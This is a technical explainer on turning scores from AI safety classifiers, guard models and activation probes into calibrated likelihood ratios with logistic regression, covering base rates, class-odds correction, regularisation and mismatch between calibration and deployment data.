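# Converting safety-classifier scores into likelihood ratios with logistic regression, and the need for calibration data that match deployment

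## Classifier scores, likelihood ratios and base rates

A safety classifier is a model that reads a prompt, response or document and assigns it a score, s, for how harmful or how much like an attack it looks. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents place these classifiers around the main model to stop requests, hold back answers or send cases to human reviewers. A higher score means a more suspicious input, but the score alone does not show how strong the evidence of harm is.

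Forensic scientists faced this problem earlier. A program that compares two voice recordings also produces a number that rises as the voices become more alike, and a court needs to know how strongly that number supports the claim that one person made both. Morrison (2021), in *Tutorial on logistic-regression calibration and fusion*, cautions against treating the absolute values of such scores as strengths of evidence. The tutorial explains a method that speaker-recognition researchers developed, which fits a logistic regression to scores from examples with known answers and uses it to convert each score into a likelihood ratio (LR). For a safety classifier, the LR is how many times more probable a score is if the input is harmful than if it is benign.

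### Where a score comes from

Many safety classifiers are guard models: language models that developers have fine-tuned to judge text. A guard model receives the user's prompt, or the prompt together with the response, inside an instruction, and its answer begins with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before producing that word it computes a raw number, a logit, for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, get a score by keeping only the logits of the two label words and rescaling them to add up to 1. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and v for the logit of "safe":

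s = e^u / (e^u + e^v) = 1 / (1 + e^(v − u))

The score depends only on the gap u − v. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

Other papers compute the score differently. For Meta's Llama Guard, *TWGuard* (2026) uses the unscaled probability of the first token, or 1 minus that probability if the token is "safe". For IBM's family of guard models, *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) separately adds up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" and "No" among the 20 most likely tokens, rescales the two sums, and calls the result the "probability of risk". If a model puts 0.6 on "unsafe", 0.1 on "safe" and the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.86 with rescaling and 0.6 without it.

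A probe instead reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. These are vectors of numbers that the model computes anyway while processing a prompt, so the probe needs very little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, a linear probe. It takes the activation vector of each token at one middle layer, multiplies it by a learned vector of weights, averages the results over the prompt, adds a constant and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with the same S-shaped function as above. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

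A score of 0.88 need not mean that 88 out of 100 such inputs are harmful. Kramár and colleagues train their probes to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that is lowest, on average, when predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. That gives some reason to treat the scores as probabilities on data like the training data, but much less reason on other data. Even on the training data, the scores reflect whatever mix of harmful and benign examples the developers assembled. A large network can also become more confident than its accuracy warrants.

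### What providers mean by their scores

Customers of commercial moderation services have less information for interpreting a score, because the model behind it is closed. Liu and colleagues excluded these services from their tests, saying that the scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". The providers' definitions of their scores support that view, and the definitions differ between providers.

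OpenAI's current developer guide, *Moderation*, defines a score as the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the input contains content of a given category. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions, and adds that policies built on them "may need recalibration over time" as the underlying model changes. In the guide's sample output, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence with a score of 0.86 but is not flagged for graphic violence, where it scores 0.38. A developer posted an image flagged for violence at 0.35 in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, so a flag does not require a score above 0.5. An older version of the documentation, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, included the sentence "The scores should not be interpreted as probabilities," which is not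 in the current guide. Mozilla.ai, which publishes software that wraps the service, calls the scores "calibrated" in *OpenAI Moderation*, but OpenAI does not claim this in its guide.

Google Cloud's *Moderate text* defines its confidence score as the likelihood that a text belongs to a category, but tells users they "shouldn't depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy". Google also separates likelihood from severity. "The robot punched me" may get a higher score than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader may find the second more violent. Sightengine's *What do the confidence scores returned by the API mean?* ties its text score to how likely it is that someone would find the text problematic. That score may well be a probability, but someone finding a text problematic is a different event from the text being harmful.

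Amazon and Microsoft grade severity instead. *Score definitions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a score that moves in steps of 0.2 and measures how closely the content matches the definition of a category such as hate or jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). AWS says this score does not express the model's confidence, and it gives confidence scores only for personal data. Microsoft rates content as safe, low, medium or high according to what the text depicts. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* says that the company chose its default threshold for the best performance on an internal test set, and that customers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate when the model changes.

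A 0.8 from AWS and a 0.8 from OpenAI therefore mean different things, and neither definition includes how often harmless inputs reach 0.8. A severity grade can still serve as evidence once someone measures how often harmful and benign inputs receive it, because those two rates give its likelihood ratio.

### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

The definition compares the same score in two populations:

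LR(s) = p(s | harmful) / p(s | benign)

The bar means "given that the input is". Both terms are proportions if scores are discrete and probability densities if they are continuous. Suppose 4% of harmful inputs and 0.2% of benign inputs receive a score of 0.8. The LR of that score is 4 / 0.2 = 20. An LR of 1 means the score is uninformative, and an LR below 1 is evidence that the input is benign.

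To get from there to a chance of harm takes one more ingredient, the base rate: the share of inputs that are harmful before anyone looks at a score. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p / (1 − p):

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

The prior odds are the base rate in odds form, and the posterior odds are the odds of harm after seeing the score. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and an LR of 20, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the posterior odds are 20 to 999, which is a probability of 20 / 1,019, or about 2%.

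Counting gives the same answer. Among a million inputs, 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are benign. Of these, 40 harmful inputs (4%) and 1,998 benign ones (0.2%) get a grade of 0.8, so 40 of the 2,038 inputs with that grade are harmful, or about 2%. The grade multiplies the odds of harm by 20, but most inputs with that grade are still benign because benign inputs are so much more common overall. With a base rate of 1 in 10, the same grade would mean a 69% chance of harm.

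Researchers often work with the natural logarithm of the LR. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses log LRs to distinguish between hypotheses about a model's hidden instructions. It gives the probability corresponding to a true log LR of Λ as 1 / (1 + e^(−Λ)) when the prior odds are equal. This is the guard-model formula with Λ in place of the gap u − v. A gap of 2 would therefore mean an 88% chance that an input is harmful if the gap were the true log LR and harmful and benign inputs were equally common. If only 1 in 1,000 inputs were harmful, the same LR (about 7.4) would mean a 0.7% chance.

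### The likelihood ratio of a flag

Many systems keep only a yes or no: they flag every input that scores at or above a threshold. Two rates describe such a flag. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs that reach the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that do. It follows that:

- LR of a flag = TPR / FPR
- LR of no flag = (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

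*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on email classifiers, describes a classifier that catches 90% of malicious emails at an FPR of 1% and sends 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts, which implies about 50,000 legitimate emails a day. A flag has an LR of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, and the absence of a flag has an LR of 0.10 / 0.99, about 0.1. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a flagged email has an 8% chance of being malicious and an unflagged one has about a 1 in 9,900 chance. If the true FPR is 1.5%, analysts receive 750 legitimate emails a day, the LR of a flag drops to 60, and the chance that a flagged email is malicious falls to less than 6%.

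An evaluation can also understate the FPR if it sets the threshold on the same benign examples it tests on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates detectors for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads). It reports detection rates at an FPR of 1%, because a deployed detector sees benign material far more often than attacks. The paper sets the threshold on the benign examples used in the evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance.

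A flag also discards information because its LR pools all scores above the threshold, and a score just above the threshold is usually weaker evidence than one far above it. Kramár and colleagues use this difference by trusting their probe at extreme scores and passing the uncertain middle, less than 10% of cases, to a more expensive language model.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well scores rank harmful inputs above benign ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) defines as the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, with 0.5 for chance. Calibration is whether the stated strength of evidence agrees with what labelled data show. A classifier can have either without the other. Take four prompts, two of them harmful, and read each score as a probability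 at equal prior odds:

| Prompt | Truth | Score | LR that the score would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 | 19 |
| B | harmful | 0.90 | 9 |
| C | benign | 0.85 | 5.7 |
| D | benign | 0.80 | 4 |

Both harmful prompts score higher than both benign ones, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But all four implied LRs are above 1, so even the scores of the benign prompts, C and D, count as evidence of harm, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag all four prompts. A classifier that gives every prompt 0.5 has the opposite problem. Its scores are calibrated, because half of the prompts are harmful, but they are useless for telling the prompts apart.

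Recalibration corrects only the first fault. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools that predict violent re-offending, proves that any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves the TPR and FPR, and therefore their ratio, unchanged at the corresponding threshold. Such a transformation can move C and D below an LR of 1, but it cannot reorder inputs that the classifier ranked wrongly. Real classifiers can also do well on one property and poorly on the other. On jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues measured an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8% for the guard model WildGuard, but an average gap of 34.9 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

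### One ratio for many base rates

A calibrated probability reflects the base rate in the training set. Bayes' rule allows this base rate to be removed by converting the probability to odds and dividing by the odds in the training set, as *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) does.

The lower the base rate of harm, the less likely it is that an input with a given LR is harmful, and base rates differ widely among the benchmarks that Padhi and colleagues use to test Granite Guardian. In AegisSafetyTest, 233 of 359 prompts are harmful; in ToxicChat, which consists of real user queries to a chatbot demo, 362 of 2,853 are. If a score correctly indicates an 88% chance of harm on AegisSafetyTest, dividing the corresponding odds by the prior odds gives an LR of about 4. With the same LR, the chance of harm is 37% on ToxicChat and 0.4% on a service where 1 input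 in 1,000 is harmful. HarmBench's prompt set has 239 harmful prompts and no benign ones, so it can't be used to calculate an LR, which requires the probability of the score among benign prompts as its denominator.

A threshold has a similar limitation, since it fixes one trade-off between missed harm and false alarms for one population. Suppose two services both want to review any input with at least a 2% chance of harm. The service with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 should review inputs with an LR of about 20 or more, while the one with a base rate of 1 in 100 should start at an LR of about 2. A single published cut-off can't suit both services, but if the provider published LRs, each could apply its own base rate.

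Applying the LR from AegisSafetyTest to ToxicChat assumes that harmful prompts have the same score distribution in both sets, that benign prompts do too, and that only the proportions differ. This is a strong assumption because AegisSafetyTest draws on material that Anthropic collected for harmlessness training, and its benign prompts may score as much more harmful than chatbot users' ordinary questions. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines a closely related problem by setting thresholds once on curated prompts and once on real users' prompts. A provider, or anyone else, can calibrate a classifier on one set of inputs for use on another only if the LR learned on the first also holds for the second.

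## How logistic regression converts a score into a likelihood ratio

Getting LRs from a safety classifier requires a calibration set of scored inputs with known labels, n1 of them harmful and n0 benign. Logistic regression uses this set to estimate the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' score densities directly, with just a slope and an intercept. Fellner, Ulery and colleagues (2006) point out in *Fusion by Logistic Regression*, a report on fingerprint and face matching, that estimating each density separately is more work than necessary, because only their ratio matters.

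The calibration data should be new to the classifier, because a classifier usually separates its training examples better than later ones. Morrison (2021), in *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics*, recommends a separate dataset and a simple map from score to LR. A complex model has many parameters to estimate from limited data, but a moderate number of examples can be enough to estimate a two-parameter map well.

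### Fitting the curve

From here on, s is the score on the logit scale, which for a guard model is the gap u − v between the logits of its two label words. Logistic regression assumes that the log odds of harm change in a straight line with the score:

log [P(harmful | s) / P(benign | s)] = a + b s

The left side is the logit of P(harmful | s). Solving for the probability gives the familiar S-shaped curve:

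P(harmful | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b s)))

Software fits the curve by trying different values of a and b. For each pair, it uses the curve to compute the probability p that each calibration input is harmful, then adds up log p over the harmful inputs and log(1 − p) over the benign ones. It searches for the pair with the highest total. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, and it is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy loss that Kramár and colleagues use to train their probes. Machine-learning researchers call the procedure Platt scaling, after Platt (1999).

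At the best fit, the fitted probabilities add up to the number of harmful inputs in the calibration set. If 80% of the set is harmful, the average fitted probability is therefore 80%, even if only 1 input in 1,000 is harmful in deployment. For each score, the curve gives the probability that an input from the calibration set is harmful, and converting that probability to an LR takes one more step.

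### Removing the class odds

Within the calibration set, the prior odds of harm are n1/n0. Bayes' rule in logarithms says that the log posterior odds equal the log LR plus the log prior odds, so

a + b s = log LR(s) + log(n1/n0)

and therefore

log LR(s) = a + b s − log(n1/n0)

Subtracting the correction completes the conversion. The correction is a constant, so it shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. Subtracting it from the log odds is equivalent to dividing the odds by the training-set odds.

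The other way to make the correction is to weight the examples so that both classes count equally in the fit. The prior odds are then 1, their logarithm is 0, and a + b s is already the log LR. Morrison and Poh (2018), in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, weight each class by the other class's share of the data. With 800 harmful and 200 benign examples, each harmful example gets a weight of 0.2 and each benign one 0.8, for a total of 160 per class. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), which applies the method to disputed texts, notes that the output is a log LR only under equal class priors. Ordinary logistic-regression software does not weight the classes equally by default, so this step is easy to miss. Subtracting log(n1/n0) after an equally weighted fit would make the correction twice, introducing an error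 as large as the original one in the opposite direction.

### Why the calibration set can be rich in harmful examples

If 1 in 1,000 inputs to a service is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 10 harmful inputs, which is too few to fit a model well. Developers therefore collect harmful examples deliberately. Epidemiologists do something similar when they study rare diseases. In a case-control study, they choose how many patients and how many healthy people to recruit, then examine how an exposure relates to the disease.

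Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can analyse case-control data with ordinary logistic regression, as if they had followed a random sample of people to see who fell ill. Anderson had proved a version for discrete variables in 1972. To see why this works, suppose someone duplicates every harmful example in a calibration set. The odds of harm double at every score, so the log-odds line shifts up by log 2 and keeps its slope.

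Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling*, re-prove the result and show that in large samples the ordinary estimate of the slope is as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be without further assumptions about the distribution of the explanatory variable. They also note that the intercept of the disease model can't be estimated from case-control data, because it depends on how common the disease is in the population, and the researchers chose the numbers of cases and controls. An LR doesn't need that intercept because it excludes the base rate. The intercept of the log LR is a − log(n1/n0), and both terms are available from the calibration data.

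The argument requires the harmful examples to be a fair sample of harmful inputs and the benign examples to be a fair sample of benign ones. The next section covers this condition. The argument also requires the log LR to be linear in s. If it is curved, adding harmful examples changes which part of the curve the line fits best, so the slope changes along with the intercept. Subtracting the class odds can then give different LRs from weighting the classes equally.

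### When the straight line is exact

The standard case in which the line is exact has Gaussian scores in both classes with the same variance. Let the benign scores have mean m0, the harmful scores mean m1, and both a standard deviation of σ. The log of each density is a constant minus (s − mean)² / 2σ², and the constants cancel in the ratio:

log LR(s) = [(s − m0)² − (s − m1)²] / 2σ²

Multiplying out the squares, the s² terms cancel too, leaving

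log LR(s) = [(m1 − m0) / σ²] s − (m1² − m0²) / 2σ²

The slope is the distance between the means divided by the variance. The line crosses zero, where LR = 1, halfway between the two means.

If a guard model's scores have mean −3 for benign prompts and mean 3 for harmful prompts, both with standard deviation 2, the slope is 6/4 = 1.5 and the intercept is 0, so log LR = 1.5 s. A prompt with s = 2 has a log LR of 3 and an LR of about 20. On the scale from 0 to 1, this prompt scores 0.88. Treating s itself as the log LR would give an LR of only 7.4, so the model is underconfident.

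Now suppose the developers fit the curve to a calibration set that is 80% harmful. The class odds are 4, so the fit returns an intercept of log 4, about 1.39, and the same slope of 1.5. If they forget to subtract 1.39, every LR is four times too large, and the prompt with s = 2 appears to have an LR of about 80. The last two columns of the table apply each LR to a service with a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

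| Score s | Correct LR | LR without the correction | Chance of harm, correct LR | Chance of harm, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 2% | 7% |
| 4 | 403 | 1,614 | 29% | 62% |

The error can also go the other way. If 1% of the calibration set is harmful, the uncorrected output at s = 2 is 20/99, or about 0.2, so decent evidence of harm looks like evidence that the prompt is benign.

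Equal-variance Gaussians produce a straight line, but so do other pairs of distributions, such as two exponentials with different rates. Logistic regression has an advantage over fitting the two densities because it only has to get their ratio right. Morrison and Poh note that it gives the same answer as the Gaussian formula when the Gaussian assumptions hold and there are enough data, and that it is more robust when those assumptions fail.

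Correct LRs can also be recognised by their distribution. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, derive the condition that "the LR of the LR is the LR". If a system reports an LR of 20, that value should occur 20 times as often among harmful inputs as among benign ones. The paper also shows that if calibrated log LRs are Gaussian in one class, they must be Gaussian in the other, with the same variance and with means of equal size and opposite sign. The variance must be twice the positive mean. The running example meets these conditions, since its log LRs have means of −4.5 and 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives a variance of 9. The uncorrected version fails because its means, about −3.1 and 5.9, differ in size.

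### Where the line fails

With real scores, there is rarely a guarantee that the log LR is linear in the score. Fellner and colleagues checked this by plotting the fitted log LR over a direct estimate of the log density ratio, using 186,867 pairs of fingerprint and face images. For the face matchers, they had to add squares and sometimes higher powers of the score to fit a curve instead of a line. They advise looking at the data before choosing the form of the model, and histograms of the two classes are often enough. They also warn against trusting such a curve beyond the range of the scores used to fit it.

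Unequal variances are a common cause of curvature. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, use an example in which the target class has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the other class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The s² terms no longer cancel, and the log LR becomes a parabola:

log LR(s) = 0.375 s² + 0.75 s − 1.82

The LR reaches its minimum, 0.11, at s = −1. Below that point, lower scores are stronger evidence for the target class, and the LR is about 45 at s = −5. For a safety classifier, this would mean that no score is strong evidence that an input is benign, and that a very low score is evidence that it is harmful. This happens because the harmful scores are more spread out, though real scores may not follow a Gaussian that far into the tail. A straight line with a positive slope can't reproduce the minimum or the increase at lower scores.

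If the log LR is curved, an operator has to choose where on the scale the line should fit well. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, tested this choice on a speaker recogniser, fitting several versions of the line to about 120 million scores and evaluating them on about 80 million others. Logistic regression was closer to the ideal at low thresholds. A fitting rule that put more weight on high thresholds did better at LRs of about 100 and 1,000, which were the ones that mattered in that evaluation. The same region matters for a service with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, because an input there needs an LR of about 1,000 before it is more likely harmful than benign. Brümmer and Doddington caution that the advantage may not hold for small calibration sets or other recognisers, and most safety calibration sets are far smaller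 than theirs.

Scores that pile up near 0 or 1 cause another problem. In the running example, half of the harmful prompts score above 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 1. A line fitted to that scale has to give scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 almost the same LR, although their LRs in the example are about 1,000 and about 1,000,000. Converting scores to logits before fitting solves this by separating the two scores, whose logits are 4.6 and 9.2. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) proves that its multi-class method, which works on logits, becomes Platt scaling when there are only two classes.

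Some systems round scores to exactly 0 or 1, and taking logits doesn't help with these scores because their logits are infinite. Fellner and colleagues found spikes at such values in most of their matchers, and one matcher also returned −1, possibly to signal that it could not judge the pair. They give a spike its own term in the regression, equal to 1 at that value and 0 elsewhere. In effect, the spike gets its own LR, which is the share of one class with that score divided by the share of the other. If 5% of harmful prompts and 50% of benign ones score exactly 0, a score of 0 has an LR of 0.1. The term cannot be estimated when a spike occurs in only one class, which is why Fellner and colleagues could not estimate one for the top of the scale.

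When a classifier is good and the calibration set is small, every harmful example can score above every benign one. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the best slope is infinite. In practice the software stops after some number of steps and returns whatever slope it has reached. Morrison and Poh observe that the result is unlikely to predict well for new scores that fall between the two groups or close to them. A calibration set of blatant attacks and plainly innocent questions is likely to cause this problem, and the LRs it yields then depend on the software's stopping rule.

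### Regularisation and limits on reported ratios

Regularisation keeps the slope finite. Platt regularised the fit by making the labels slightly less certain. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) describes his method, which changes the target for each positive example from 1 to (n1 + 1)/(n1 + 2) and the target for each negative example from 0 to 1/(n0 + 2), where n1 and n0 are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 800 harmful and 200 benign examples, the targets are 0.9988 and 0.005. Pushing every probability all the way to 0 or 1 then no longer improves the fit.

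Morrison and Poh add pseudodata instead. At every score in the calibration set, they place two artificial examples, one with each label, and they give all the artificial examples a total weight equal to κ real examples. They suggest a κ of at most 0.1 to avoid numerical problems, and of 1 or more to shrink LRs towards 1. They use 5 in their own tests and acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary. Because the total weight is fixed, the pseudodata have less influence as the amount of real data grows.

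This kind of regularisation works best when the classes are weighted equally. The artificial pairs pull the fitted probability towards 0.5, which corresponds to an LR of 1 only if the prior odds in the fit are 1. In an unweighted set that is 80% harmful, the prior odds are 4, so a probability of 0.5 gives an LR of 0.25, and the regularisation pulls the LR towards a value that favours the harmless class.

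The usual method estimates a and b and then treats the estimates as exact. For very small calibration sets, there is also a Bayesian approach, which averages over the plausible values of a and b. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) reports a clear advantage for the Bayesian approach in a simulated forensic case built from real speaker-recognition scores.

Even a finite slope can produce LRs that no data support. The fitted line extends indefinitely, so a prompt with s = 8 in the running example would get an LR of about 160,000, whether or not anyone has seen a benign prompt score that high. Morrison and Poh describe a rule for capping such values, called the empirical lower and upper bounds. Each bound is the LR at which one additional misleading example in the calibration data would make the system worse, for a decision-maker who uses that LR as a threshold, than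 a system that always answers LR = 1. Any LR beyond a bound is replaced by the bound.

The rule implies a ceiling on the LR. Suppose none of 1,000 benign examples reaches a high threshold t. One extra false alarm would make the false-positive rate 1 in 1,001. A decision-maker who acts only on LRs above t weighs the false-positive rate t times as heavily as the rate of missed harm. Once t exceeds 1,001, that single false alarm outweighs any benefit the system could provide. So 1,000 benign examples can't support an LR much above 1,000, and by the same reasoning n1 harmful examples can't support an LR much below 1/n1. Morrison and Poh criticise the abrupt cut-off because a score far beyond the bound gets the same LR as one just past it. An operator can still use raw scores to decide which capped inputs to review first.

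The ceiling is generous because it assumes that a handful of examples near the threshold is enough. Brümmer and de Villiers recommend a stricter rule of thumb from the speech researcher George Doddington: a calibration set should be large enough to produce at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at every threshold of interest. In the running example, a threshold at s = 2 flags 0.6% of benign prompts and misses 31% of harmful ones, so the rule requires about 4,800 benign and 100 harmful examples. A threshold at an LR of 1,000 requires about 40 harmful examples and more than 400,000 benign ones. The number of benign examples therefore limits the strength of evidence that a classifier can credibly report, although developers usually put their effort into collecting harmful ones.

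### Other maps from score to likelihood ratio

According to the encyclopaedia article *Platt scaling*, a 2017 paper introduced temperature scaling, which multiplies a network's logits by a single constant chosen on held-out data. For a guard model, this amounts to fitting the slope b and fixing the intercept a at 0. In the running example, an intercept of 0 is correct if the classes have equal weight, because the two means lie symmetrically around 0. But temperature scaling cannot correct a classifier that scores everything too high. It also gives the wrong slope if 80% of the calibration set is harmful, because there is no intercept to absorb the log odds of log 4.

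Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a weaker assumption, that a higher score never means weaker evidence of harm. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm fits it by sorting the examples by score and giving each harmful one the value 1 and each benign one 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next, PAV merges the two and replaces both with their average, repeating until the values never fall as the score rises. Six examples in the order benign, benign, harmful, benign, harmful, harmful end up with 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The middle pair contains a third of the harmful examples and a third of the benign ones, so its LR is 1. The bottom pair gets an LR of 0 and the top pair an infinite one, which shows why PAV needs limits on its LRs even more than a straight line does.

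PAV gives the same result whether scores are on the logit scale or the scale from 0 to 1, and no other non-decreasing map fits the calibration data better. How well it does on new data probably depends on the amount of calibration data. Brümmer and de Villiers found that logistic regression usually did better than PAV on independent tests, and according to Morrison, PAV tends to overfit because its constraints are weak. But with their 120 million scores, Brümmer and Doddington got very similar results from PAV and their best straight lines.

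Constrained Gaussian models assume that the scores in both classes are Gaussian with the same variance. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer compute the class means, m1 and m0, and a common variance v. The slope is then (m1 − m0)/v, and the intercept is minus the slope times the midpoint of the means. This requires no iteration, and no correction for class odds because each mean is computed from one class alone. They compared this method with logistic regression on 25 sets of voice comparisons with recordings of different lengths, fitting on 427,375 comparisons and testing on about 10 million. The average log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), a penalty for misleading LRs, was 0.375 for the Gaussian method and 0.376 for logistic regression. However, the scores in that test were close to Gaussian, and they do not recommend the method in general. A newer method, *Bi-Gaussianized calibration*, warps the scores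 so that the resulting log LRs approach a perfectly calibrated pair of distributions. In reported tests, it gave better calibration than logistic regression on both synthetic and real data, even when the scores departed from the usual assumptions.

Logistic regression can also combine several scores, such as those from a guard model and a probe running in the same service. The formula becomes a + b1 s1 + b2 s2, minus the class odds as before. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) uses this method to merge systems that compare writing styles. Multiplying the LRs of two classifiers that react to the same words would count the same evidence twice, and fitting the weights jointly guards against this.

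### From Platt scaling to speaker recognition

Support vector machines were then among the leading classifiers, but they did not output probabilities. Platt trained the machine as usual and then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert its outputs into probabilities. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin et al., 2007) later gave an algorithm for fitting the curve that reliably converges. This line of work aimed to estimate probabilities for data like the calibration data, so there was little reason to remove that data's class odds.

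Speaker recognition researchers had a reason to use likelihood ratios, because the prior odds that two recordings share a speaker differ from case to case. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer date the change to around 2004, when researchers began to judge systems over a range of thresholds instead of at a single one. The FoCal software made logistic-regression calibration easy to apply. In 2010 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the field's main evaluations, lowered the effective prior in its test from about 0.09 to 0.001. Participants did not at first know how to calibrate for the new prior, and NIST itself underestimated how many test comparisons it would need. The BOSARIS toolkit of 2011 was a response to that experience. By 2012 NIST was asking for likelihood ratios in place of yes-or-no decisions. Safety classifiers on services with little harmful traffic face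 much the same problem as speaker recognisers did in 2010, because they too must be calibrated for a low prior.

### What theory guarantees

Platt scaling long had little theory behind it. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove that under certain conditions it is calibrated and the best possible map of its kind. They assume that the classifier scores an input by a weighted sum of its features, as a linear probe does, and that the features are Gaussian. The true probability of the positive class is a probit function of a weighted sum of the same features, with weights that the classifier has learned only imperfectly. The probit is an S-shaped curve very close to the logistic one, and Platt scaling fits a curve of the same shape to held-out data.

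As the held-out set grows, the fitted curve converges to an exactly calibrated one. No other function of the classifier's score comes closer to the true probabilities on average, as measured by squared error, Kullback–Leibler divergence or any other loss in the same broad family. The proof also gives the curve's slope, which depends on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. If the angle is 0, the score doesn't need to be scaled down. At 60 degrees, with a standard probit and weights scaled to unit length, the correct slope is 0.38 times the slope at 0 degrees. A classifier that has learned the wrong direction therefore needs its scores scaled down, and Platt scaling finds the right amount without requiring the angle.

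*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* appears to contradict this only because it drops the assumptions. It constructs a classifier with four possible scores for which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with infinite data. It also proves that no method can guarantee a low expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, for every possible distribution unless its output changes mostly in steps, which rules out any smooth curve. Isotonic regression has a guarantee for all distributions on a related measure, the worst total gap over any interval of scores. But the guarantee is loose. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it only limits that gap to 0.35, and lowering the limit to 0.035 takes a million examples.

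According to *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025), the lack of a universal guarantee is most serious when classes are unbalanced or when scores are skewed or have several peaks. Safety data may well have unbalanced classes, because attacks are rare, and scores with several peaks, because attacks come in distinct types that a classifier may score quite differently. Li and Sur expect their result to extend beyond Gaussian features to others without heavy tails, and their experiments support that. The theorem still requires the held-out examples and the later inputs to come from the same distribution.

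## Which differences between calibration data and deployment change the likelihood ratio

An LR fitted on a calibration set holds in deployment if harmful inputs have the same score distribution in both places and benign inputs do too:

p_cal(s | harmful) = p_dep(s | harmful)

p_cal(s | benign) = p_dep(s | benign)

The share of harmful inputs appears in neither equation.

These conditions are slightly stricter than necessary, because both distributions can change while their ratio stays the same. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) calls this an "invariant density ratio". In the running example, harmful prompts have a mean score of 3 and benign prompts a mean of −3, both with a standard deviation of 2. If another filter removed every prompt that scores between −1 and 1, every remaining score would keep its LR, because both classes happen to lose the same share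 of their prompts, 14%. If the filter instead removed scores between 0 and 2, it would remove 24% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the benign ones, and the remaining LRs would all rise by about a quarter.

### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a service starts to receive ten times as many attacks, of the same kinds as before, while its other users behave as they did. The score distributions for attacks and for other use both stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove more generally, in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, that if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so does the distribution of any fixed classifier's outputs within each class. The proof requires only that the classifier receives the input and not the label, so it also applies to inaccurate and uncalibrated classifiers.

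A benchmark in which half the prompts are harmful can therefore give correct LRs for a service where 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful. In the running example, a prompt with s = 2 has an LR of 20 in both places. The chance that it is harmful is 95% on the benchmark and 2% on the service.

Carrying over the 95% probability instead of the LR of 20 overstates the log odds at every score by 6.9, the difference between the two log prior odds. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that when the base rate changes by different amounts in different groups, the error also differs between groups. If attacks increase only among anonymous accounts, an old probability becomes more misleading for those accounts than for others, but a shared LR stays correct for both.

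A simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also supports using quantities measured separately for each class. The simulation concerns language models that grade answers as right or wrong. The test set was always 50% right, while the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75% right. An accuracy estimate based on the judge's error rates within each class remained unbiased, but the estimates that assumed other quantities stayed the same across the two sets did not.

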